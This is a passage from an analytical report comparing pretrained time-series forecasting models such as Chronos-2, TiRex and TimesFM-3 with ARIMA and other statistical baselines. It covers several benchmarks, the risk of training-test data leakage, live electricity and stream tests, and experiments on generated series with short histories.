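Since October 2025 the benchmark's public repository, autogluon's *fev-bench*, has also included each model's error on each task, scaled by the size of the quantity being forecast. Grouping these errors by frequency shows which frequencies account for the lead. The ratios below are geometric means of a pretrained model's error divided by the statistical ensemble's, so a value below 1 favours the pretrained model. Chronos-2 can use covariates, while the original TiRex uses only each series' own past. The table leaves out 11 tasks for which the ensemble has no result of its own.

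| Frequency | Tasks | Chronos-2 | TiRex | Tasks where the ensemble beat Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly or faster | 36 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Daily | 19 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Weekly | 17 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Monthly | 8 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Quarterly or yearly | 9 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 4 |

On hourly and faster data, Chronos-2 has 39% less error than the ensemble and wins every task. On monthly data the difference is 5%, and TiRex has no lead. On quarterly and yearly data the ensemble is slightly ahead of Chronos-2, but the two are level when one task, yearly tourism by country, is excluded. Seventeen tasks at monthly or slower frequencies are too few to separate methods this close, but their results are consistent with those from the much larger M4 sample, where the statistical combination and TimesFM-3 were also nearly tied.

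Covariates account for part of Chronos-2's lead. On daily sales at the Rossmann drugstore chain, Chronos-2's error is 0.120, compared with 0.225 for TiRex and 0.228 for the ensemble. On German electricity prices, the errors are 0.291 for Chronos-2, 0.579 for TiRex and 0.602 for the ensemble. ARIMA can use covariates too, so these results are weak evidence that Chronos-2 would beat an ARIMA model that included them. TiRex's results are a better measure of how much a pretrained model gains from a series' past alone.

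### TIME, a third benchmark

Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *It's TIME*, built a benchmark of 98 tasks from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, which reduces the risk that a model has trained on the test data. They chose forecast horizons to match practical needs. *Toto 2.0* (2026) reports that three sizes of Datadog's model took the top three places in May, ahead of Chronos-2, and that the largest had a geometric-mean CRPS of 0.532. Jain and Sen put TimesFM-3 first in August, and Mistral put Timestral first in October.

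The same few models therefore lead on all three benchmarks, so their high rank is unlikely to depend on one collection of data. But these published comparisons on TIME are between pretrained models, so they don't measure the lead over ARIMA. TIME would be useful for measuring that lead because 14 of its 50 datasets are economic and nine are monthly, while only six of GIFT-Eval's 55 are economic and five are monthly.

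### Why automatic ARIMA struggles with fast data

Hourly data usually have more than one cycle. Electricity demand, for example, repeats every 24 hours and every 168, because weekends differ from weekdays. The seasonal ARIMA model has a single period $m$. With $m=24$, its forecast for Monday morning depends heavily on Sunday morning's demand, and raising $m$ to 168 makes the search for a model very slow. A pretrained model can use both cycles if its context covers a few weeks.

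Long horizons cause a second problem, which affects the intervals more than the central forecast. If the software differences a series once and finds no further structure, the standard deviation of the forecast error grows with the square root of the horizon. Suppose a server's load, which ranges from 0% to 100%, typically moves by 2 percentage points per step. At 900 steps the standard deviation of the error is $2\sqrt{900}=60$ points, so the 80% interval is wider than the whole range.

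Results on server data suggest that the intervals matter a great deal. The *BOOM leaderboard* ranks models on monitoring data from Datadog, with scores relative to the naive forecast:

| Model | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai 1.1, base | 0.710 | 0.428 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.824 | 0.736 |
| AutoETS | 0.842 | 1.975 |
| AutoTheta | 1.123 | 1.018 |

Moirai's point forecasts have 14% less error than AutoARIMA's, while its CRPS is 42% lower. AutoETS gives better point forecasts than the naive method but has almost twice the CRPS, so its intervals must be very poor. When a developer reports a large lead in CRPS over a classical model, much of that lead may come from the intervals rather than the point forecasts.

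ARIMA's weakness on such data doesn't by itself show that pretraining helps. In the 2024 GIFT-Eval results for long horizons, AutoARIMA had a CRPS of 0.843 and the large Moirai model 0.539. PatchTST, a transformer that Aksu and colleagues trained separately on each dataset, beat both with 0.437. At short horizons, Moirai was slightly ahead of PatchTST, at 0.602 against 0.628.

### The objection to weak baselines

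Hyndman's complaint about missing, badly tuned or uncombined statistical methods draws on "LLMs and Foundational Models: Not (Yet) as Good as Hoped" (2024), an article by the forecasting researcher Christoph Bergmeir. Hyndman calls it the strongest independent critique of pretrained models. Bergmeir checked the results reported in papers and found that the models often performed well below what the papers claimed.

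In 2024, Nixtla publicly compared the first Chronos with an ensemble that combined forecasts from four automatic statistical methods. Nixtla maintains a popular library of such methods and also sells TimeGPT. On data from the M competitions and a tourism competition, the ensemble was more accurate and faster. The Chronos developers replied with a comparison on a wider range of datasets, in which Chronos was about as accurate as the ensemble and ran faster. The choice of data probably explains much of the disagreement, since competition series are mostly monthly, quarterly or yearly.

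The complaint that evaluations leave out statistical baselines no longer applies to the benchmarks. GIFT-Eval includes five statistical methods, and fev-bench adds an ensemble. The complaint does apply to the announcements of TimesFM-3 and Timestral. Meyer and colleagues also leave statistical methods out of their ranking because, they say, pretrained models systematically outperform them. That is true of the overall scores, but not of the fev-bench tasks with monthly or less frequent data.

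Some of the statistical baselines show clear signs of having been run badly. AutoTheta's CRPS on GIFT-Eval's energy data is more than twice that of the seasonal naive forecast. On fev-bench's hourly air quality task, AutoETS has nine times the seasonal naive forecast's error. A forecaster who checked the results would have discarded these forecasts.

AutoARIMA also almost certainly failed on ten fev-bench tasks, seven of them with data recorded every 10 or 15 minutes. Its error on these tasks is identical to the seasonal naive forecast's, which fev-bench substitutes when a model crashes or runs out of time. A day of 15-minute data is a season of 96 steps, and searching through seasonal models of that length takes a long time. Failures like these weaken the usual argument that classical methods are fast and need little compute.

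However, the failures account for very little of Chronos-2's overall lead. Its error is 26% lower than the ensemble's across all 100 tasks, and 25% lower excluding the 11 tasks for which the ensemble has no result of its own.

**Uncombined baselines.** On the remaining 89 tasks, the ensemble has 6% less error than AutoARIMA and Chronos-2 has 29% less. Averaging therefore closes only a small part of the gap, compared with about four fifths on the M4 sample. This difference again comes from the frequency of the data. On fev-bench's eight monthly tasks, Chronos-2's lead is 11% over AutoARIMA and 5% over the ensemble, so a paper that tested only AutoARIMA on monthly data would overstate the lead by a factor of about two.

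### Whether better classical models could close the gap

The objection still holds for monthly, quarterly and yearly data. A simple average of classical forecasts is about as accurate there as the pretrained models, so a benchmark that leaves out this average gives a misleading result. Hyndman also warns that a single score across many domains can obscure how a model performs on the kind of series a business has. GIFT-Eval's overall score has this problem because monthly and slower data count for 7% of it.

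Better implementation would have to achieve much more on hourly and faster data, where a classical method would need 29% less error than the ensemble to match TiRex, which uses only the same past values. Averaging forecasts reduces error by far less than that. Modelling the daily and weekly cycles together might reduce it enough, for example with an ARIMA model that adds sine and cosine terms for each cycle. Neither GIFT-Eval's five statistical baselines nor the individual methods in fev-bench's October 2025 results include such a model. The pretrained models' lead on fast data is therefore over automatic methods with one seasonal period, and how much of it would remain against a specialist's model is unknown.

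## Forecasts of data the models cannot have seen

Pretrained models have their largest leads on data recorded hourly or more often, but those leads were measured on public benchmarks whose test values were often available before developers trained the models. Some of the advantage may therefore come from models having memorized the test values.

### Test series in the training data

Leakage is direct when a model's training set included the test series. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) is the source of Hyndman's figure that 6% of 401 datasets were never used in training. No single model trained on all of the other 94%. Each laboratory chose its own mix, so one model's training data is often another's test data. For example, Lag-Llama trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that the developers of Chronos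 and TimesFM used as a zero-shot test.

Overlaps between training and test data are hard to spot because people rename, rescale and resample datasets when they republish them. GIFT-Eval tests models on solar power output in Alabama. Amazon trained the first Chronos on solar data for every US state, which came from the same original provider but partly at different sampling intervals. TiRex and Toto were trained without the solar data as a precaution.

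Testing a model on data it has already trained on can greatly inflate its scores. In one 2024 benchmark, some of the pretrained models had trained on three of the test datasets. Meyer and colleagues put those models' advantage in squared error on these three at 47% to 184%, which must be a percentage of the smaller error, since an error cannot fall by more than 100%. On the other datasets, the best pretrained model was ahead by 0.3% to 14%. The three datasets may also have suited these models for other reasons.

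A comparison of two versions of Moirai comes closer to an experiment. The original was trained on 0.1% of the data that Aksu and colleagues later set aside for testing, and they trained a second version without that data. Meyer and colleagues calculate that the original's mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) was lower than the second version's by 8 percentage points at short horizons, 15 at medium and 29 at long ones. The difference was 4 points for the smallest model and 34 for the largest, which suggests that larger models memorise more.

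These averages measure the effect of leakage only roughly, because the two versions also trained on different collections. In the table behind the averages, the same six pairs of results appear under two different datasets, probably through a copying error, so one of the largest gaps counts twice. On taxi data at the medium horizon, the version with leakage was less accurate at all three sizes. The comparison supports the claim that a small overlap can matter, but it doesn't establish precisely how much.

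### Shared shocks

A model can also learn about a test period from other series. Suppose it was trained on the German share index DAX up to the end of 2020 and is tested on forecasts of the American S&P 500 from early 2020. It has never trained on the S&P 500, but it has trained on a crash of the same shape in the same weeks. This is indirect leakage, and removing the test series from the training data doesn't prevent it.

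Meyer and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment with passenger and traffic counts in Madrid. Two models were trained on bus, road and train series and tested on metro series, which neither had seen in training. The mean absolute error was 439 when the training series stopped before the metro test period began, and 248, or 43% less, when they continued to the end of that period.

Nearly all the training series in the Madrid experiment were closely related to the target, which isn't true of a large pretraining collection. To reduce the share of related series, Meyer and colleagues trained a small transformer on 484 series, of which seven were share indices from outside the S&P 500. The indices stopped in December 2019 in one version of the training data and ran through 2020 in the other. The extra year made up about 1,600 of 205,000 observations. The model then forecast the S&P 500 for 2020,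 with ten random starting points for each version.

Up to 1 May 2020, the average error was 190 with the extra year and 217 without it, or 12% lower, and the version with the extra year was better in eight of the ten runs. For the rest of 2020, both versions had an average error of about 108. The test covers only one crash and one series, so it shows that diluted leakage can help but doesn't measure its effect on a benchmark of thousands of series.

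To avoid direct leakage, Meyer and colleagues propose using only test values recorded after the latest training data of any model in the comparison. Generated series also avoid direct leakage, but they can't show how well a model forecasts real demand or weather.

### A year of electricity data

*TS-Arena* (2026) presents a platform that enforces this order in time. At the start of each round, the platform publishes the latest 1,000 values of each series. Participants must submit forecasts before the next value exists, so they have at most 15 minutes or an hour, depending on the data. The platform scores the forecasts once the outcomes arrive. It began with 186 series of electricity prices, consumption and generation from the German regulator's SMARD service, US grid operators and the Finnish grid operator. Forecasts cover either one day of 15-minute values or three days of hourly values.

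The platform's developers produced the 2025 results afterwards by running the models on more than 5,000 past rounds. They entered each model only in rounds from its release date onward, so its training data could not have included the outcomes. However, nobody had registered these forecasts in advance.

The platform ranks models by Elo rating, a chess system based on wins and losses against each opponent in the same round. Chronos-2 came first with 1289, followed by TiRex with 1270, Moirai 2 with 1263 and TimesFM-2.5 with 1240, but their confidence intervals overlap. The best simple rule, the seasonal naive forecast, scored 922. On the usual chess scale, that gap means Chronos-2 would win about 89% of rounds against it.

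Average errors are harder to compare because newer models took part in fewer months. The largest version of Chronos-Bolt and the seasonal naive forecast both ran all year. Chronos-Bolt's MASE was 0.723, 26% below the seasonal naive forecast's 0.975. The table shows the gap for each type of series.

| Series | SMARD, one day | SMARD, three days | US grids, one day | US grids, three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
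| Consumption | 60% | 64% | 20% | 20% |
| Price | 20% | 25% | 28% | 22% |
| Generation | 25% | 4% | 27% | 14% |

In the SMARD data, the lead is largest for consumption and almost disappears for generation three days ahead. Wind and solar output depend on the weather, and the platform supplied no weather forecasts. The platform also left out coal and gas generation, which often stays at zero for long periods and then jumps, so the remaining series are easier to forecast from their past values.

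The 26% lead over the seasonal naive forecast in *TS-Arena* cannot come from leakage, and it is not far from the one-third lead that the newest models achieve on GIFT-Eval. But *TS-Arena* has no ARIMA or exponential smoothing baseline, so these results don't show how much of the lead a classical model would have matched.

### Live streams outside the electricity market

*Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (Nicolaysen, 2026) describes another live benchmark, Impermanent, which collects counts of stars, code uploads, proposed changes and reported issues on the software site GitHub. These counts reflect people's attention, so they follow different patterns from electricity demand. Four pretrained models, including Chronos-2, must produce point forecasts and distributions at each cutoff, before the outcomes exist.

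*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes ARIMA and scores each model only on values that appear after the model has joined the benchmark. The paper reports results for the ten of its 17 registered public data streams that arrived without gaps during a month in mid-2026. The table gives the root mean squared error of Chronos-2, ARIMA and the best of four classical methods: ARIMA, ETS, a moving average and the seasonal naive forecast. The last column compares Chronos-2's error with that of the best classical method.

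| Stream | Chronos-2 | ARIMA | Best classical method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin price | 484 | 665 | 543 (ETS) | −11% |
| Fine particles in Shanghai's air | 11.4 | 15.3 | 15.3 (ARIMA) | −25% |
| Earthquakes worldwide | 2.83 | 3.27 | 3.18 (ETS) | −11% |
| Flow of the Potomac river | 19.7 | 26.4 | 23.9 (ETS) | −18% |
| Water level, San Francisco | 0.318 | 0.731 | 0.731 (ARIMA) | −56% |
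| Wave height at a buoy | 0.892 | 0.807 | 0.807 (ARIMA) | +11% |
| Temperature in Shanghai, NASA | 1.29 | 3.10 | 1.50 (seasonal naive) | −14% |
| Temperature in Shanghai, Open-Meteo | 1.07 | 2.62 | 1.37 (seasonal naive) | −22% |
| Temperature, San Francisco airport | 1.08 | 0.93 | 0.93 (ARIMA) | +16% |
| Views of one Wikipedia article | 8.42 | 29.2 | 26.9 (moving average) | −69% |

Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 all beat ARIMA on the same eight streams and lost to it on the same two. Chronos-2's geometric mean error was 37% lower than ARIMA's, but this ARIMA model was a weak baseline. Its error on Shanghai's temperature was about twice that of repeating an earlier day's values, so it almost certainly did not model the daily cycle. Chronos-2's error was 25% lower than that of the best classical method for each stream, or 17% lower without the Wikipedia article. This comparison is somewhat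 unfair to Chronos-2, because nobody could have known in advance which classical method would do best.

Wen and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the CRPS, by which Moirai 2 ranked first and Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 ranked lowest among the pretrained models, the reverse of their order on older benchmarks. They attribute the reversal to changing data that static benchmarks can't capture.

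A scoring inconsistency is more likely. On the Bitcoin price, Moirai 2's root mean squared error is 18% higher than Chronos-2's, yet its CRPS is about a fourteenth of Chronos-2's. Better intervals could not produce such a difference. Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and the classical methods appear to have CRPS values on a different scale, or from a different period, than the other pretrained models. In the benchmark's own weekly CRPS rankings, Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN (a pretrained model for tables, adapted to forecasting) each led at times, but Moirai 2 never did. The comparison with ARIMA above uses only methods from the first group, so this problem probably doesn't affect it.

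### Carbon intensity in nine Nordic zones

The Nordic test has fewer kinds of data but a stronger ARIMA baseline. Nicolaysen forecast the carbon intensity of electricity (grams of carbon dioxide equivalent emitted per kilowatt-hour) in five Norwegian and four Swedish price zones. Each forecast covers the next 96 hours. Before running any pretrained model, Nicolaysen fixed the design, analysis code and decision rule and had them timestamped. This prevents an analyst from trying several comparisons and reporting only the most favourable.

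The ARIMA model and a set of boosted trees came unchanged from Nicolaysen's earlier forecasting project. The ARIMA model has orders (2,0,1)(1,1,0) and a 24-hour season. The pretrained models were Chronos-2 and the smallest and largest versions of Timestral. No method used covariates. The table gives the MAPE averaged over the nine zones.

| Method | 2025, 361 start dates | October 2026, 14 start dates |
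|---|---|---|
| Timestral, 209 million weights | 6.21% | 8.01% |
| Timestral, 5 million weights | 6.25% | 8.42% |
| Chronos-2 | 6.40% | 8.49% |
| Boosted trees | 7.35% | 9.22% |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 7.56% | 9.33% |

In 2025 the pretrained models had 15% to 18% less error than ARIMA and beat it in all nine zones. Repeating the previous week's values gave an error of 9.12%. ARIMA's improvement over that rule was therefore more than half as large as the best pretrained model's. If the same were true of the electricity series in *TS-Arena*, the 26% lead there would be much smaller against a seasonal ARIMA model.

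Re-estimating the ARIMA model regularly and adding a weekly cycle might have narrowed the gap. Nicolaysen estimated its coefficients only once, on data up to the end of 2023, and applied them to the 45 days before each forecast. The pretrained models received up to 8,192 hours of data, or about 341 days.

Leakage is possible in the 2025 results because Mistral doesn't disclose Timestral's training data. It isn't possible for the 14 start dates from 16 to 29 October 2026, which all come after Timestral's release on 15 October. Nicolaysen made these forecasts in November, after the outcomes were known, but the models' weights were already fixed.

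All three pretrained models were again more accurate than both baselines, by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points. Nicolaysen had calculated beforehand that a test with 14 start dates would reliably detect only differences of about 3 points or more, and so recorded all six comparisons as "not determined". That rule is cautious, since the calculation used the variation in the difference between ARIMA and boosted trees, and four of the six comparisons passed an ordinary significance test. But the 96-hour forecasts overlap and cover little more than two weeks of weather, so they contain much less information than 14 independent tests.

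In one Norwegian zone, the carbon intensity didn't change during those weeks, so almost every method had an error of zero. In another, more than half the hourly values were missing and were interpolated. In the six zones without such gaps, the pretrained models' lead was slightly larger, between 1.0 and 1.7 points.

The pretrained models' lead over ARIMA was 15% to 18% in 2025 and 9% to 14% in October 2026. Leakage, chance or a different season could explain the decline, which was too small to indicate contamination under Nicolaysen's test. The pretrained models kept a clearer lead in their forecast distributions. In October, their CRPS was 21% to 24% below ARIMA's, a difference that passed the preregistered test. Their 80% intervals contained 81% to 84% of outcomes, much like ARIMA's, so their better score didn't come from understating uncertainty.

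### New traffic and grid data, and one household

Researchers can also reduce the risk of leakage by collecting data themselves or using private data. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) tests Chronos-2, TiRex, Moirai 2, Sundial, TimesFM and Toto on two recently collected series. One is the number of vehicles per second at a junction in Iași, Romania, over two hours. The other is the hourly load on Poland's grid over 17 months in 2024 and 2025. The paper also uses the price since 1993 of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Developers could easily have included this price series in training. The table gives the sMAPE for the shortest and longest horizons.

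| Series and horizon | Best pretrained model reported | ARIMA | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, 10 seconds | 17% | 22% | 32%, running average |
| Traffic, 30 minutes | 28% | over 65% | over 35%, running average |
| Polish load, 12 hours | 3.9% | 14% | 13%, running average |
| Polish load, 28 days | 6.4% | 19% | |
| SPY, 1 day | 0.80% | | 0.79%, random walk with drift |
| SPY, 252 days | 8.3% | 9.7% | 9.7%, random walk with drift |

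The pretrained models clearly beat ARIMA on Polish load, but ARIMA did no better than forecasting the recent average. Michael and colleagues fixed its orders in advance, and its poor result suggests that it had no daily cycle. They don't include a seasonal naive forecast either. The test therefore shows that pretrained models recognise a daily cycle in data they are unlikely to have trained on, which an ARIMA model without seasonal terms can't do. It doesn't measure their advantage over a well-specified seasonal ARIMA. The Polish data also overlap in time with other electricity data that developers may have used for training, so indirect leakage is still possible.

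On SPY, the best pretrained model and the random walk were equally accurate one day ahead. TiRex's lead in year-long forecasts is hard to interpret, because the test has only about 30 windows and includes the crashes of 2008 and 2020, which also appear in many training series.

In forecasts of traffic half an hour ahead, TimesFM's 80% intervals contained only 7% of outcomes, while coverage for Chronos-2 and TiRex was within 6 percentage points of 80%. The two-hour recording was long enough for only two forecasts of that length, so these results suggest that TimesFM can be overconfident but are too limited to rank the models reliably.

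*How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* tests forecasts of one home's daily electricity consumption in 2023 and 2024. A single household's consumption is less regular than a grid's, which averages out the habits of millions of people. When forecasting 128 days from the previous 128, a fine-tuned TimesFM model with 500 million weights had a mean absolute error of 4.49. SAMFormer, a network with fewer than 50,000 weights trained only on this household's data, had an error of 4.28, or 5% less.

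The paper concludes that a small dedicated model can be the better choice when the data differ from the pretraining data, but its other results weaken that conclusion. With the same context and horizon, TiRex had an error of 3.78 without fine-tuning, which is lower than both models' errors, although the test days may not have been the same. TimeGPT's error was 6.91, so the choice of pretrained model mattered more than the choice between a pretrained and a dedicated one. The test covers one home and has no ARIMA or naive baseline, so it can't show whether any of these forecasts was good.

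### How much of the lead remains

The October results from the Nordic zones can be roughly compared with those from fev-bench, since both score whole distributions. On fev-bench's hourly and faster tasks, TiRex, which uses only a series' own past, had 29% less error than the statistical ensemble. In the Nordic zones, three pretrained models that also used only the past had 21% to 24% less error than a seasonal ARIMA model. If the two results were fully comparable, about three quarters of the lead would remain when leakage is impossible. But an ensemble is usually harder to beat than a single ARIMA model, so the true share may be lower. On point forecasts, the Nordic lead was only 9% to 14%.

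Leakage therefore doesn't explain most of the pretrained models' advantage on hourly electricity data. The advantage is clearest where daily and weekly cycles are strong, as in electricity consumption. It is small or absent for forecasts of electricity generation several days ahead, and for wave height, temperature at San Francisco airport and daily share prices.

None of these tests includes an average of several statistical forecasts, and their published results cover only series recorded daily or more often. They therefore don't settle how well pretrained models forecast monthly and quarterly series, where the models had little or no lead over the benchmarks even though leakage may have helped them. A separate test on economic indicators from 2025 and 2026 covers some of those series.

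## TimesFM-3 against ARIMA on generated series and short histories

Researchers can also rule out leaked test values by generating the series themselves. Because they write the formula, they know which classical model has the right form for it. Ebrahim and El-Kotory compared TimesFM-3 with classical methods on 7,200 such series. They used nine processes and four history lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 values), with 200 series for each of the 36 combinations, or scenarios. Every method forecast the next 12 values.

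| Process | What it produces | Classical model of the right form |
|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | Fluctuations around a fixed mean | ARIMA |
| ARMA(1,1) | The same, with a moving-average term | ARIMA |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift | A wandering series that rises on average | ARIMA |
| Seasonal ARIMA | A yearly pattern that shifts over time | ARIMA |
| ETS | A slowly changing level, slope and yearly pattern | ETS |
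| Structural break | A nearly steady level with one large jump | None |
| Logistic growth | S-shaped growth towards a ceiling | None |
| Intermittent demand | Sales in 30% of periods, otherwise zero | None |
| AR(1) with GARCH errors | Calm and turbulent stretches around a fixed mean | ARIMA, for the centre only |

The classical methods ran on the default settings of an open-source package and were given the correct seasonal period, while TimesFM-3 was given only the values. Supplying the period is close to ordinary practice, since an analyst usually knows that data are monthly.

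Ebrahim and El-Kotory wrote down five hypotheses before producing any forecasts. They expected ARIMA and ETS to beat TimesFM-3 on the processes those models match, with the largest margin on the shortest histories. None of the five held up in full, and with 24 values the result was the opposite of what they expected. The only outside timestamp on the hypotheses is from the day after the first forecasts, so readers have to trust the researchers' own file records that the hypotheses came first.

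### Typical and worst results

Each ratio in the table is a method's mean MASE divided by that of the best method in the same scenario. The last column excludes the two seasonal scenarios with only 24 months of data.

| Method | Scenarios won | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without two-year seasonal series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 16 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| AutoARIMA | 10 | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
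| Statistical combination | 2 | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| AutoETS | 2 | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Seasonal naive | 4 | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 2 | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |

In a typical scenario, TimesFM-3 and AutoARIMA are almost equally accurate. TimesFM-3 is significantly better in 11 scenarios and AutoARIMA in 9. The other 16 comparisons are inconclusive, because 200 series are too few to detect most differences below about 6%. The two methods differ more clearly in their worst cases. TimesFM-3's error is never more than 31% above the best method's, while AutoARIMA's is more than double the best method's in one scenario.

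The statistical combination did much worse here than on M4, and TimesFM-3 beat it in 27 of the 30 comparisons where the difference was significant. The combination becomes much less accurate when one of its members fails badly. On the seasonal ARIMA process with 96 values, AutoARIMA has a MASE of 0.886, but AutoETS has 2.407 and Theta 2.910, so the combination has 1.839. On real M4 series the three methods have similar errors, and averaging their forecasts helps.

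Other pretrained models have larger worst-case ratios than TimesFM-3. In a later comparison of 15 methods, the worst ratio was 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt. AutoARIMA's was still 2.22.

### Why two years of monthly data are too few

AutoARIMA does worst on the seasonal ARIMA process, even though ARIMA is the right kind of model for it. The table gives the MASE at each length.

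| Months of history | Seasonal naive | AutoETS | AutoARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.029 | 3.602 | 2.284 | 1.321 |
| 48 | 1.021 | 1.720 | 1.014 | 1.295 |
| 96 | 1.005 | 2.407 | 0.886 | 1.124 |
| 200 | 1.053 | 1.085 | 0.886 | 1.161 |

The process is ARIMA(1,0,0)(1,1,0)$_{12}$ with a seasonal coefficient of 0.5. If we ignore its short-term component, half of each year-on-year change carries over into the next year. For example, if this June was 4 units above last June, the best forecast for next June is another 2 units higher. To estimate the coefficient, the software has to compare each month's year-on-year change with the same month's change a year later. Two years of data contain only one change per calendar month, so there are no pairs to compare, while four years contain 36 changes and 24 pairs.

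Ebrahim and El-Kotory confirmed the problem by giving ARIMA the correct orders, so that it only had to estimate the coefficients. With 24 months of data, the estimation failed to converge on 156 of the 200 series.

Because the 24-month series were so short, AutoARIMA selected a non-seasonal model for all of them. Its forecasts therefore settle towards a mean and miss the yearly pattern. AutoETS also selected non-seasonal models for most series, and the AICc formula helps explain why. For monthly data, a seasonal ETS model without a trend has 15 parameters, compared with 3 for the simplest non-seasonal model. With 24 observations, their AICc penalties are 90 and 7.2, so the seasonal model has the lower AICc only if it reduces the error variance by a factor of about 31. With 48 observations, the required factor falls to 2.2.

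The same thing happened on series generated by an ETS process. With 24 months of history, AutoETS had a MASE of 3.025, compared with 1.139 for the seasonal naive forecast and 1.152 for TimesFM-3. AutoETS fits the right type of model, but that doesn't help when the history is too short to estimate the model's parameters. The seasonal naive forecast avoids this problem because it has no parameters to estimate.

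A different implementation of the classical methods, in R, failed in the same way on two-year histories, so a programming error isn't the cause. But a programming error does explain the AutoETS result at 96 months, where the R version scores 1.04 and the Python package that Ebrahim and El-Kotory used scores 2.41.

### Four or more years of seasonal data

With histories of 48 months or more, AutoARIMA's error is 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's on the seasonal ARIMA process and 4% to 12% lower on the ETS process. On the seasonal ARIMA process, TimesFM-3 is less accurate than even the seasonal naive forecast at every history length. Adding the month of the year as a covariate made TimesFM-3 less accurate in seven of the eight seasonal scenarios, so missing calendar information doesn't seem to explain its larger errors.

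On non-seasonal data, AutoARIMA loses accuracy mainly because it has to choose its orders. With 24 values from the AR(1) process, AutoARIMA has a MASE of 1.485 and TimesFM-3 has 1.417, but ARIMA with the correct orders has 1.351. Across the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes at that length, having to choose the orders raises AutoARIMA's error by 10% to 14%.

Forecasters could recover some of this loss by using other series to learn which ARIMA orders tend to work. *MetaARIMA* (2026) tests this approach on monthly data from the M1 and M3 competitions and a tourism dataset. Chronos-2 was the most accurate method overall. On two of the three datasets, the ARIMA models with learned orders tied with Chronos-2 or came second, ahead of Moirai 2 and TimesFM. As with FFORMA, a small statistical model benefits from pooled data without a large network.

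### Breaks, growth curves and GARCH errors

The structural break is a jump in level of ten times the noise's standard deviation, 70% of the way through the history. A good forecast starts from the new level. TimesFM-3 had the lowest error with 48 and 96 values, by 4% to 5%, while AutoETS was slightly better with 24 and 200. The methods differed more in their intervals. The classical 80% intervals contained 97% to nearly 100% of outcomes, because a method that treats the jump as ordinary noise overestimates the uncertainty. TimesFM-3's intervals contained 83% to 89% and were about half as wide. In a history of 24 values, for example, changes from one value to the next normally have a variance of about 8, but the single jump of 20 units raises their average square to about 26.

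Results on logistic growth depend on where on the curve the history ends. With a history of 48 values, TimesFM-3 has a MASE of 0.751 and AutoARIMA 1.076. With 96 values, TimesFM-3 has 0.959 and AutoARIMA 1.329, but Theta beats both with 0.821. Theta forecasts that trends will weaken, which suits a curve that is flattening out.

On the AR(1) process with GARCH errors, TimesFM-3 and AutoARIMA forecast the centre about equally well, differing by 4% or less at every length. TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained 81% of outcomes, while AutoARIMA's contained 76%. The changing variance explains little of AutoARIMA's shortfall, because its intervals contained only 77% to 78% of outcomes on the two similar processes with constant variance. Error in the estimated coefficients is a more likely cause.

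Average coverage also doesn't show whether intervals widen at the right times. In the earlier GARCH example, the variance averages 2 but rises to 3.4 after a 4% fall. A constant 80% interval of ±1.81 would contain the next day's shock 67% of the time after that fall and 82% of the time after a day with no surprise. A GARCH model adjusts the width each day. Ebrahim and El-Kotory didn't test a GARCH model or report coverage separately for calm and turbulent periods, so their results don't show whether TimesFM-3 can replace GARCH.

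### Intermittent demand

TimesFM-3's largest apparent advantage is on the intermittent series, where its MASE is 22% to 27% below that of the best general-purpose classical method, but it has no advantage there over much simpler forecasts. The table gives the range over the four lengths. RMSSE, the squared-error score from M5, rewards forecasts of the mean.

| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE | Quantile loss |
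|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 | |
| Mean and quantiles of past sales | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 | 0.282–0.314 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 | 0.288–0.325 |
| TimesFM-3, mean of its quantiles | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 | 0.288–0.325 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.924–0.996 | 0.698–0.765 | 0.341–0.380 |

A forecast of zero in every period has a lower MASE than TimesFM-3 at every length. TimesFM-3 scores well on MASE because its median forecasts are close to zero, which is far below average sales. Averaging its nine quantiles removes most of this bias and gives forecasts about as accurate on RMSSE as the average of past sales.

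TimesFM-3's forecast distribution is better than AutoARIMA's, but AutoARIMA's is badly wrong for this kind of data. AutoARIMA assumes a normal distribution, and a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as these sales gives a 28% chance of negative sales. The quantiles of past sales, which need no model, score slightly better than TimesFM-3 at every length.

This process suits simple summaries of past sales because each period's sales are independent of the others. Real demand also responds to seasons, prices and promotions, which a pretrained model might be able to use.

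### More than two years ahead

Ebrahim and El-Kotory later regenerated the nine processes with a forecast horizon of 48 steps. The table gives the worst ratios for each part of that horizon, excluding logistic growth.

| Steps ahead | TimesFM-3 | Chronos-2 | AutoARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 1.31 | 2.94 | 2.11 |
| 13–24 | 1.39 | 2.71 | 1.60 |
| 25–48 | 1.80 | 3.33 | 1.41 |

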